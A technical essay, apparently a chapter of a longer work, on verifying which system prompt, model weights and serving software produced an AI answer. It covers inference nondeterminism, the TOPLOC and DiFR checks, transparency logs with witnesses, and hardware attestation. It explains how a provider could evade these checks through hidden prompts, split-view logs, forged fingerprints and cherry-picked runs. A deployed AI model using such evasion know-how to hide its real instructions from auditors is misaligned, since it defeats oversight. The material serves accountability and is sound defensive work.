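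### Prompt, software and weights

The idea of reproducible builds applies differently to each part of an AI service. The source text of a system prompt is also what the model receives, so there is nothing to rebuild, and two people with copies can simply compare them.

Reproducible builds could be more useful for the software that assembles the prompt than for the model itself. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on an update to this kind of code. If xAI had published the code and made its builds reproducible, a careful reader might have found where it added the extra text to the prompt.

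Rebuilding the serving software is possible in principle, but current practice falls well short of Debian's. Much AI software is written in Python, and *No Snake Oil*, as summarised by Reproducible Builds, studied 12,180 popular releases of Python packages. Rebuilds were identical to the published packages in 15.4% of cases with one automatic rebuilding tool and 19.1% with another. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences it can classify as harmless. Among rebuilds from equivalent source, it accepted 60.2% for the first tool and 78.9% for the second. That is much more useful, but anyone relying on the program must also trust its rules about which differences are harmless.

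Even a perfectly reproducible build would not have revealed the compiler fault behind one of Anthropic's three bugs in 2025, because anyone who used the same compiler would have got the same faulty program.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily hash the weights to check that they are the ones the developer released. But weights resemble a compiled program more than source code, since a developer produces them from training data and training software. Rebuilding them would mean training the model again and getting exactly the same numbers. An outsider would need all the data in the original order, every random choice and a huge amount of computing power, and even then tiny rounding differences between chips would change the result.

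Researchers have solved the rounding problem for small models. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reproduced training runs exactly across three types of graphics chip. They computed at higher precision than necessary, rounded the intermediate results, and had the original trainer record which way to round in close cases. Their largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. The checker also has to repeat the whole training run.

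Exact retraining would help someone check whether a developer secretly trained a model to favour certain products. But a hash of the finished weights is enough to identify which model is answering, if something ties the hash to the answer.

### Why the same input can give different answers

A verifier who has the weights, the prompt and the question can run the model again to test whether they produced a given answer, but the second answer may differ even when the provider is honest.

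Sampling is the best-known reason and the easiest to deal with. The software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier with the same seed gets the same numbers. Users can also set the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token.

Setting the temperature to zero still isn't enough to make a language model's output reproducible. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different answers.

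The cause is rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

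In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines attributes the varying order of addition mainly to changes in server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch grows and shrinks with demand. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. Many programmers had assumed that the order varies because a graphics chip does thousands of calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication on such a chip gives exactly the same result every time.

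So the answer to a parent's question about ibuprofen can depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. The numerical differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can decide which one the model picks. If the model writes "ask" in one run and "check" in another, everything after that word may differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the chips also matter, and that reasoning models are especially sensitive because an early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

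Thinking Machines fixed the batch problem by rewriting the affected calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a forum summary, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, all 1,000 runs then gave the same answer, but the time for one job rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS has since built a similar option into SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models.

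Every answer that a provider wanted others to reproduce exactly would take that extra time. The fix also works only if the verifier uses the same type of chip and the same software as the provider. A more practical approach is to accept small differences and work out how large a difference an honest provider could produce.

### Comparing the model's internal numbers

A verifier can check an answer without generating it again, by having the model process the prompt and the finished answer together in a single pass. This gives the probabilities at every position at once. Karvonen and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of normal generation.

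In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a small fingerprint of the calculation along with the answer. The fingerprint is made from activations, the intermediate numbers a model produces as it processes text. For every 32 new tokens, TOPLOC stores the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer in 258 bytes. It uses the largest because rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones.

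The verifier runs the same text through the model and compares the numbers. A computer stores each one as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. When Ong and colleagues ran the same model honestly on different chips and software, they never saw more than 28 exponents differ.

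The researchers then added system prompts that the verifier didn't know about. One told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement when users asked about health, another to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, and a third, only a few words long, to praise tacos in every answer. The lowest mismatch counts for the three prompts were 95, 74 and 67, so every altered answer failed verification. TOPLOC also detected every substitution of one model for another among the four tested.

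This result is much clearer than outsiders can get from answers alone, but Ong and colleagues expect small prompt changes to be considerably harder to detect. Their three prompts pushed the model in obvious directions, and they didn't test a change like one extra sentence in a 27,000-character prompt.

The method has a more serious weakness against deliberate deception. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could produce a text by any means, run it through the genuine model afterwards, and send perfect fingerprints. A provider could hide a prompt in the same way. For example, a shop's assistant could write its answer under the instruction "recommend our own brand first". The shop would then run the published prompt and the finished answer through the model and send the fingerprints from that second run. A provider that only wants to save money gains less from this, because it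 still has to run the genuine model over every answer.

### Comparing the tokens themselves

DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues released in November 2025, closes most of this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. The provider and the verifier use the same seed. At each position, the serving software gives every possible token a total of

ℓ + *T* × *g*,

where ℓ is the model's own score for the token, *T* is the temperature and *g* is a random number that depends on the seed. The token with the highest total wins. The verifier calculates the same totals and subtracts the total of the token the provider returned from the highest one.

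Suppose the temperature is 1 and the next word could be "doctor", "pharmacist" or "aspirin". The model scores them 4.6, 5.0 and 1.0, and the random numbers are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding these gives totals of 5.5, 5.3 and 1.2, so the verifier expects "doctor", which has the highest total. If the provider returned "doctor", the difference is 0. If it returned "pharmacist", the difference is 0.2, which rounding might explain. If it returned "aspirin", the difference is 4.3, which rounding almost certainly wouldn't explain.

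In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens to get a score, then compares it with scores from honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models with up to about 30 billion weights. With 300 tokens, a randomly chosen score from a model with weights rounded to 4 bits exceeded a randomly chosen honest score more than 99.9% of the time. Milder rounding, which affected only the model's stored working results, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

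The shared seed makes it much harder for a provider to use a secret prompt undetected. The answer would have to contain the same tokens that the published prompt and the seed would have produced, in which case the secret prompt made no difference to that answer. The customer has to choose the seed, because otherwise the provider could try many seeds and keep an answer it liked.

The verifier can also pick ordinary answers to check after the provider has sent them, so the provider has no test questions to recognise.

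DiFR still depends on deciding what counts as honest. For the largest of the three models, one legitimate set-up that used different serving software differed from the reference about as much as the milder rounding did, and the researchers left it out of their main comparison. When they pooled honest runs from different chips, the basic test could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, even with 10,000 tokens. It did detect the change when the verifier's equipment matched the provider's.

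Zhou and colleagues build this judgement into their definition of an honest service. For every input *x*, they require that

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε,

where *S* is what the provider serves, *M*\* is the model the customer paid for, *D* measures how far apart their answers are, and ε is the allowed difference. A company and its customers could easily disagree about ε, since a looser limit makes room for cheaper computation.

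Karvonen and colleagues also tested DiFR on five companies that serve a small Llama model. They used temperature zero, so they didn't need to share seeds. Groq's answers were close to those of the original weights, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertises. The other three companies' answers differed more. The researchers examined two of these companies, Cerebras and DeepInfra, and found an older message format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. So DiFR can detect a discrepancy caused by the prompt, but a person had to identify the cause. A dishonest company could pass this kind of audit by behaving well only at temperature zero.

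### Who can run these checks?

Both TOPLOC and DiFR require the verifier to have the model's weights, so they are useful to customers who buy access to open-weight models and to companies that want to check their own servers. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, mention the company's 2025 token-selection bug as the kind of fault they hope to catch. They simulated a similar bug by choosing 1% of tokens without regard to the model's probabilities, and DiFR detected it in a small Llama model from a modest number of tokens.

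Members of the public can't rerun a closed-weight model's answers, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Publishing the weights wouldn't be enough, because the verifier also needs the exact input. Someone with the weights of Claude Opus 5 but only its published prompt would get mismatches even from an honest service. For assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, only the company's staff and any auditors it gives full access can rerun an answer, so anyone else would need a proof of the computation that keeps the weights secret.

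## What would a transparency log of prompts and models add?

People who can't rerun an answer can still hold a company to what it said it was running, as long as the company can't secretly change that claim. A signed hash doesn't prevent this, because the company could sign one hash for journalists and another for customers, or replace last month's hash and deny that the old one existed.

A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which readers can detect later changes and deletions. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* adds that everybody should see the same list. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* says the operator has to stand by every entry publicly and permanently.

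### Eight prompts in a Merkle tree

Most such logs use a Merkle tree, in which each hash summarises the two hashes below it. If a provider has logged eight versions of a prompt, the log software hashes each version to get h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring pairs, so that h12 = H(h1, h2), and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left.

```
                   root
            /                \
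         h1234              h5678
        /     \            /     \
      h12     h34        h56     h78
      / \     / \        / \     / \
    h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The provider signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed summary is called a checkpoint. If somebody later changes a word of version 3, h3 changes, and so do h34, h1234 and the root. *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's specification for logs of website certificates, also requires one marker in front of each entry and another in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

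A reader who has the text of version 3 can confirm that it is in the log without downloading the other seven versions. The reader computes h3 from the text, and the log supplies h4, h12 and h5678, which together form an inclusion proof. The reader hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, h12 with h34 to get h1234, and h1234 with h5678 to get the root, which should match the signed one. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

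A consistency proof shows that the provider has only added to the log. Suppose a reader saved the checkpoint when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The log supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The reader hashes h1234 with h56, which should give the old root. The reader then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, and hashes h1234 with that, which should give the new root. If both match, the first six entries have not changed. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

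Neither proof shows that an entry is the latest one. A provider could send a valid proof for version 3 long after it had logged version 8. Valsorda lists this as a limitation. Checking for newer entries means downloading the whole log, but even a log of thousands of prompts would be small enough to download easily.

### Split views and witnesses

An operator can also keep two trees. It could show journalists a log in which version 8 of the shop's prompt recommends the cheapest product, and show investors one in which version 8 recommends the shop's own brand. Both groups would receive valid proofs. This attack is called a split view, and Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their specification doesn't prevent it.

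Readers can catch a split view by comparing their checkpoints. If a journalist and an investor both have a checkpoint for eight entries and the roots differ, the two signatures prove that the operator kept two histories. But the readers have to think of comparing them, and the operator may have shown these two different histories because they would never do so.

A witness is an independent service that does this comparing for readers. It stores the last checkpoint it saw from each log. When the operator sends a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof and adds its signature only if the new log extends the old one. Readers then reject any checkpoint that too few witnesses have signed. Witnesses need very little storage or computing power, so volunteers can run them for free. But they don't check the entries' contents, so they would also sign a log full of false prompts.

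How well witnesses guard against conflicting histories depends on how many must sign. In Valsorda's example, a small directory of encryption keys, readers require signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two pairs of these witnesses share a member, so the operator could get two conflicting histories accepted only if at least one witness signed both. If readers accepted any three of ten, the operator could collect three signatures for one history and three from different witnesses for the other, without any witness breaking a rule. Valsorda's solution is to show signatures from at least eight of the ten to the people who monitor the log, since any group of eight must overlap with any group of three.

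The operator's own witness shouldn't count. Valsorda's organisation runs both the key directory and one of its three witnesses, so it could sign two conflicting histories and get a different honest witness to sign each. That hardly matters in a demonstration, but an AI company should probably choose only outside witnesses. Witnesses can also be less independent than they seem. Transparency.dev describes 15 small witness devices with custodians around the world, but one team, TrustFabric, is behind all of them.

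### Certificate Transparency

The best-known working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that protects web browsing. When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches that the site's key belongs to the bank. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can vouch for any site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), that attack led to Certificate Transparency, which lets site owners check the logs for certificates they never requested.

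Browsers make logging close to compulsory. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate normally needs signed receipts from two logs, or from three if it is valid for more than 180 days, and at least two organisations must run those logs. Chrome rejects certificates that don't meet these requirements. Firefox introduced a similar rule on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). MDN's *Certificate Transparency* says Apple also has its own requirement.

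The logs have exposed mistakes. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, a Cloudflare service that looks up the addresses of websites. Fina said it had been running internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. But anyone who stole one of them and its key could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina.

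The oldest of these certificates was 18 months old when people drew attention to them in September 2025. Cloudflare runs certificate logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but it had missed the ones for its own service. Its system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, and its staff had not turned on alerts for all of its domains because the monitoring produced too many. They also mishandled two private reports before a message to a public mailing list reached the right team. A log of prompts could fail in the same way if everyone assumed somebody else was reading it.

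Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't. If Fina had kept its certificates out of the logs, they would still have worked in those programs, and probably nobody would have found them. Logging is dependable only when the user's software rejects anything that isn't in the log.

The check that browsers run on certificates is hard to copy for prompts. A browser receives the certificate and can check the exact file it is about to rely on, but a system prompt stays on the provider's servers. The browser's maker is also usually independent of the authority that issued the certificate, whereas Anthropic makes the Claude app and writes its system prompt.

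It is also less clear who could spot a bad entry. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, but outsiders don't know which prompt a company ought to be running. The company's security staff could notice an entry that no one approved. People who extract prompts could compare their copies with the log, and journalists could look for instructions worth asking about.

### Logs for software and model files

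Software downloads are closer to certificates, because the user's computer receives the file. Google runs a public log that contains the name, version and hash of components written in the programming language Go. When a programmer adds a component, the standard Go tool checks an inclusion proof from this log. An attacker who wanted to give one victim a doctored copy would have to put its hash in the log too.

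Sigstore, a free service for signing software, records signatures in a log called Rekor. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that the log stops anyone from producing a signature and then hiding it. Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, three large sources of free software, were among the projects that adopted Sigstore's signed records between May 2024 and January 2025, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. A newer version of Rekor also has witnesses, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2*.

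Companies have also begun to sign model files. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a signed manifest that lists a hash for each of the model's files, and suggests one root hash to identify the whole model. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed the manifests for all its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025. Customers check them with NVIDIA's public certificate. That check doesn't involve a public log, so it wouldn't reveal a second signed version made for a single customer. *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a Sigstore tool, released with NVIDIA and others, that lets developers use Sigstore's signatures instead.

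Many signatures probably go unchecked. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined KServe, a widely used program for running models on a company's servers. The usual set-up downloads the weights from an address whose contents can change, and doesn't check them against anything. Operators have to set up signature verification themselves. The added time is a poor reason not to, because hashing the file while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, although a separate check afterwards can add up to 53%.

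The signed file may also differ from the one that runs. Developers usually sign the original weights, but many people who run models on their own computers use a copy that someone else has rounded to fewer bits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such copies. None recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to reproduce them exactly.

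Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four collections that disclosed most of their inputs. Using only the disclosed information, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact rounding recipe, they reproduced seven of the eight target files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. So a log would need the hash of the rounded weights the provider actually loads, and an auditor would need the recipe to connect those weights with the original model.

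### Is GitHub already a log?

A GitHub repository has some of the same protection. Git, the software it uses, gives each change a hash that also covers the previous change, so altering an old prompt changes every later hash. But the owner can replace the whole history with a new one. People who had downloaded the old history would notice when they next updated their copy, but a first-time visitor to the website would not.

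| | Release-notes page | GitHub repository | Log with independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can rewrite old entries? | The company | The company, by replacing the history | The company, but witnesses would refuse to sign |
| Who would notice? | Anyone who kept a copy | Anyone who kept a copy | Witnesses, and readers with an old checkpoint |
| Can readers see different versions? | Yes, easily | Only if GitHub helps | Only if enough witnesses help |
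| Can the company backdate an entry? | Yes | Yes, since Git accepts any date | Not if readers check the witnesses' timestamps |
| Does a new prompt have to appear before use? | No | No | Only if the serving software enforces it |

If a company is only worried about its own mistakes, a repository that updates automatically provides most of the benefits of a log with much less effort. Willison's daily copies of Anthropic's page already work a little like a witness, though readers have to trust one person. A real log adds the most when readers suspect that the company might tamper with its own record.

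The last row of the table is the most relevant to the incidents at xAI, which at first copied its prompts to GitHub by hand. A log that staff fill in by hand would have the same gaps. To close them, the serving software would have to reject any prompt without an inclusion proof.

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for the requests that models send to tools. The software puts each request in a standard form, checks it against a policy, signs it and verifies the signature before the tool runs. It then logs accepted requests. In tests it rejected over 98.7% of expired, replayed and otherwise invalid requests, and verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices.

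If prompts had been subject to a check like this, the employee who edited Grok's instructions at 3:15 a.m. one day in May 2025 would have had to log the new text before using it. Anyone watching the log could have read the line about "white genocide" before Grok's first strange reply. The old instructions that returned in July 2025 would have been harder to catch because they came from code that assembles the prompt. The check would have had to cover that code or its output.

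Jamshidi and colleagues exclude insiders and compromised serving software from their analysis. The company, or an employee with the necessary access, can bypass the check by switching it off.

### What an entry could contain

An entry for a deployed model would need to cover more than the prompt. For the shop's assistant, it might look like this:

| Field | Example | Who could check the contents |
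|---|---|---|
| Product and users | Website assistant, 90% of users | Everyone can read it |
| Core prompt | Hash of the published text | Everyone |
| Tool descriptions and hidden instructions | Commitment | An auditor |
| Software that assembles the prompt | Hash of the program | Anyone who can rebuild it |
| Weights | Commitment to the root hash of the files in use | An auditor |
| Configuration | Commitment to the precision, sampling settings and routing rules | An auditor |
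| Start time | 9 November 2026, 14:00 UTC | Everyone can read it |

Separate hashes let people check the parts they can access. For example, a customer could check the published prompt by hashing it, without seeing the weights. The entry also needs a fixed order and format, because an extra space would change its hash without changing its meaning.

The log needs to record how many users get each version, because a provider could otherwise log 50 prompts in advance and later point to whichever one suited it. If an entry records that 90% of users get one version, whatever the other 10% get needs to be logged too. Users' personal memories and preferences could never go in a public log, but an entry could state where in the prompt the software adds them.

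For the secret parts, the provider could use the kind of commitment in the shop example, which hashes the secret text together with a long random number *r*. Short settings such as "4-bit" or "8-bit" need the random number most because they are easy to guess. Email addresses can also be guessed, so Valsorda used a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can verify.

If a provider kept the same *r* while the secret text stayed the same, readers would see an unchanged commitment, which the provider couldn't reproduce after editing the text. When Anthropic removed the rule on ending conversations from its published prompt, readers couldn't tell whether the rule had moved to the hidden part. A log like this would have shown them whether the hidden part changed at the same time, but not how.

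Nobody can delete an entry from the log, which could be a problem if a prompt contained someone's personal details. Valsorda's solution is to log only a hash of the prompt and store the text elsewhere. The company could then remove the text, but the hash would remain. Readers would know that something was missing, but not whether the company had removed it to protect someone's privacy or to hide an embarrassing prompt, so an auditor might need to keep a copy.

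### Connecting the log to the running service

A transparency log proves what a company declared and when, but not what it served. As with a plain hash, the shop can log the "cheapest" prompt, collect every witness's signature, and load the "priciest" one anyway. The log does make the lie riskier, because the false entry is permanent, signed and the same for everyone.

A stronger approach is to connect the log to the service itself. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system for AI agents that handle private data. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that keeps its code and data isolated from the machine's operator. Before anything derived from the user's data leaves this area, for example in a web search, the software has to log the exact contents, the recipient and the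 reason. CORDE logs disclosures of user data, not system prompts, but a log of prompts would face the same problem, which is that a provider could run two logs.

The hardware can sign a statement of which software is running, a process known as remote attestation. This isn't enough by itself. A provider could start two copies of the log, have the agent write to one, and show the user the other, from which a disclosure is missing. Both copies run the correct software, so both pass attestation. CORDE prevents this in four steps:

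1. The log software creates a pair of keys inside its own TEE and never releases the secret one. The public key identifies that particular log.
2. Each copy of the agent's software is tied to one log key when it starts and can't switch to another.
3. Before sending any data, the user's software checks through attestation that the agent runs the expected code and uses the expected log key.
4. When the user later asks for the records, the user's software accepts only those signed under the same key.

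Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on 723 tasks in which an agent used simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Logging raised the average time per task by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the services matched a record in the log.

A provider could adapt this design so that its serving software loads a prompt only when given proof that the prompt is in a particular log. A parent's app could then check the software and the log key before sending the question about ibuprofen.

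CORDE lets a provider give each customer a separate log, because users only need to see records about their own data. This wouldn't carry over to prompts, because the provider could log a different prompt for every customer and still pass all the checks. To rule that out, users would have to know that they were all using the same log key. Shiina and colleagues suggest that a provider could publish its key and the expected software hashes in a second, public log, as Apple does with the software for its Private Cloud Compute service. Users would still have to trust the maker of the chip that signs the attestation, and someone would have to read the serving software to confirm that it refuses unlogged prompts.

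## Can hardware attestation prove which model and prompt gave an answer?

To connect a logged prompt with a running server, users need evidence that the provider can't fake. Some processors can supply it by signing reports on the software they have loaded. Each chip signs with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into it, so the company that owns the server can choose what to load but can't sign a false report without breaking the chip's protections.

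Whether an attestation report covers the system prompt depends on how the provider builds its service. Most companies that run AI on this hardware use it to keep users' data private and had little reason to consider proving what instructions a model receives.

### From launch to an encrypted connection

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) in today's data centres usually protect a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. A hypervisor is a program that runs many virtual machines on one server, and it can normally read and change everything inside them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the chip maker AMD's version, which is designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and it detects attempts to alter or swap that memory.

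Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what a protected machine has loaded. For example, if a shop runs its assistant on such a machine, a customer's app can do this check before sending a question.

1. The hypervisor loads the starting software into protected memory.
2. A separate security processor on the chip hashes that software. The result is the measurement, *M*.
3. The app connects and sends a new random number, *n*, called a nonce.
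4. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one in protected memory. It asks the security processor for a signed report that contains *M* and a hash of the public key, *pk*, and the nonce.
5. The app checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. It also checks that the report contains its own nonce and the public key it received, and that *M* equals the value it expects.
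6. If everything matches, the app uses that public key to set up an encrypted channel that ends inside the measured machine.

In short, the report is

Sign(*M*, H(*pk*, *n*)).

The nonce stops the shop from reusing Monday's report after loading the "priciest" prompt on Tuesday. The public key stops it from using a machine with the expected software to answer the app's challenge while another machine receives the question. The app also needs an expected value for *M*, because otherwise it could confirm only that a genuine chip is running some software. That value has to come from outside the server, for example from people who have rebuilt the published software or from a public log.

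A single measurement can cover many layers of software. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the system behind WhatsApp features such as message summaries. The chip's first measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up options and a small start-up program. That program contains the hash of the next layer and uses it to check that layer before loading it.

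### Graphics chips

A language model does most of its arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), which are separate from the processor. NVIDIA's recent GPUs can also sign reports. In Meta's system, the virtual machine requests the GPU's report at startup, compares it with reference values from NVIDIA, and shuts down if they don't match. The processor and the GPU then communicate over an encrypted link. The customer's app can rely on the GPU because the app has verified the software that checked the GPU.

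The GPU's attestation report covers its firmware and settings. It doesn't identify the model because the weights are loaded later, so software on the processor has to check them.

Large models usually need several GPUs, and NVIDIA's Hopper chips leave both the links between GPUs and the GPUs' own memory unencrypted, which creates a weak spot. To protect the links, Meta relies partly on their speed and on a lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. It is considering newer chips that encrypt the links.

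### The prompt has to be part of what the chip vouches for

Attestation can help a lot or almost not at all in verifying a published prompt, depending on where the server gets the prompt. The table shows three ways of building the shop's assistant, with invented hashes.

| How the server gets its prompt | *M* with the "cheapest" prompt | *M* with the "priciest" prompt | Can the customer's app tell? |
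|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt is part of the measured software | 7c1e… | b04d… | Yes, *M* changes |
| The software fetches any prompt from a database after launch | 52fa… | 52fa… | No |
| The software fetches a prompt and checks it against a hash in its measured settings | 91d3… | None; the software refuses the prompt | Yes, the assistant won't run |

In the first design, the shop publishes its prompt and the rest of its software, so anyone can work out that *M* should be 7c1e…. If the shop loads a different prompt, the app receives a different value and does not connect.

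With the second design, the shop can use any prompt it likes without forging anything. The chip is genuine, the signature is valid, and the software is what the shop published, but that software reads the prompt from a database the shop controls. A reader who sees only "attestation passed" can't tell this design from the first.

The second design would not have stopped the employee who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025. Under the first, the employee would have had to launch new machines with a new measurement, and any app that accepted only the approved measurement would have rejected them.

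The third design lets a company store its prompt separately from the software. A more flexible version accepts any logged prompt, as in the previous section, and includes the prompt's hash in the signed evidence. The company can then change the prompt without changing *M*, and the app can still check which version the machine has loaded.

The same applies to model weights. The measured software can hash the weight files as it loads them and compare the result with an expected value. If it instead downloads "the latest model" from a storage server and runs it unchecked, attestation can't show which model it is running. Numerical precision, sampling settings and routing rules must also be included in the measured settings or controlled by measured code.

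No fixed hash can cover the entire input, because the date, the user's memories and the results of web searches differ between conversations, but the measurement can cover the program that inserts them. Someone who reads that program can learn where it puts a user's memories and whether it can add any other text. The measurement doesn't cover code outside the TEE. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on code that runs before the model. If such code had run outside the TEE and passed extra instructions into an attested machine, the attestation report would still have looked normal.

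### A signed record for each answer

An encrypted channel gives evidence only to the customer. Both ends hold the same session key, so the customer could have invented the conversation, and a court would have no reason to accept a transcript as proof. To give other people evidence, the machine has to sign the answer together with a record of the model and prompt that produced it.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes such a record for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep the model and the scoring rubric secret, so that applicants don't write their proposals to please the model. But a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the approved rubric on the proposal the applicant really submitted. The design works as follows:

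1. The agency signs a list of hashes for the approved model, rubric, prompt template and serving software, and puts the list in a public log.
2. When a proposal arrives, software hashes the original file. It then removes invisible text and other places where an applicant could hide instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned version.
3. The processor launches the TEE and measures the serving software, the weights (or a verifiable pointer to them), the rubric, the prompt template and the security settings.
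4. Inside the TEE, software joins the system prompt, the rubric and the cleaned proposal, and hashes the combined input.
5. The model writes its evaluation, and the software hashes that too.
6. The software signs the whole record with a key that exists only inside this TEE and that the chip's report certifies.

The record is

*E* = {*H*orig, *H*can, *H*I, *H*O, *M*, *A*, *τ*, *O*},

where the four hashes cover the original file, the cleaned file, the model's full input and its output. *M* is the measurement, *A* is the chip's signed report, *τ* is a timestamp from an outside authority, and *O* is the evaluation itself. If an official later changes a score from 62 to 58, the output no longer matches its hash. If the agency used last year's rubric, *M* doesn't match the public list.

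A chat assistant could attach a similar record to its answer about a child's ibuprofen dose. The parent couldn't do much with the hash of the full input, because the input includes text that the provider keeps secret. But an auditor with access to that text could recompute the hash and confirm every word the model had received, including tool descriptions, memories and mid-conversation reminders. No published prompt allows this check, which would show whether the disclosure was complete for that one answer.

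The record doesn't show how many times the agency ran the model, so an official could run it five times, get five genuine records, and keep only the one with the harshest evaluation. To prevent this, the TEE would have to log every run before releasing the result, or use a seed that the agency can't choose.

Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency keeps its own list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to keep it. An AI company that kept its own list would have the same conflict, and could approve a bad prompt. The design is still a proposal and has not been tested in a working system.

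### What companies measure today

Existing attestation systems aim to show that the provider can't read or keep users' data. This requires evidence about the software, as does proving that a disclosure is accurate. But a prompt that favours a shop's own brand doesn't leak anyone's data, so an engineer who cares only about privacy can leave the prompt out of the measurement.

WhatsApp's Private Processing comes closest to covering the prompt. According to Meta, its machines load system prompts and models after launch, but only once measured software has checked each one against a signed entry in a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare. The machine includes these entries in the evidence it sends to the user's phone. This is the third design in the table, except that it uses a log instead of a fixed hash.

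Meta keeps the prompts and models private. It promises to give eligible researchers the programs that run in the system, but the researchers can't read the prompts. Outsiders could learn from the log when a prompt had changed, but not what the new prompt contains.

So Meta can tie a prompt to a machine but doesn't publish the prompt, and outsiders have no way to tie the prompt Anthropic publishes to a machine. Doing both would be much more useful than doing either alone. If Meta released the exact prompt files, researchers could hash them and look for the hashes in the log, with almost no extra work.

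Meta's system also makes it harder to give particular users a different prompt. An outside company relays the first connection and hides the user's internet address, so Meta can't direct a particular person to a particular machine. Meta could still have two approved prompts in use at once, but it would struggle to choose who gets which by routing. The log is simpler than the ones in the previous section because it doesn't use a Merkle tree, so users depend on Cloudflare to keep a single, accurate history.

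Users can also switch on reports that save the evidence from their own sessions, including the chip's signed report and Cloudflare's signatures. Otherwise, only the WhatsApp app, which Meta writes, checks the evidence.

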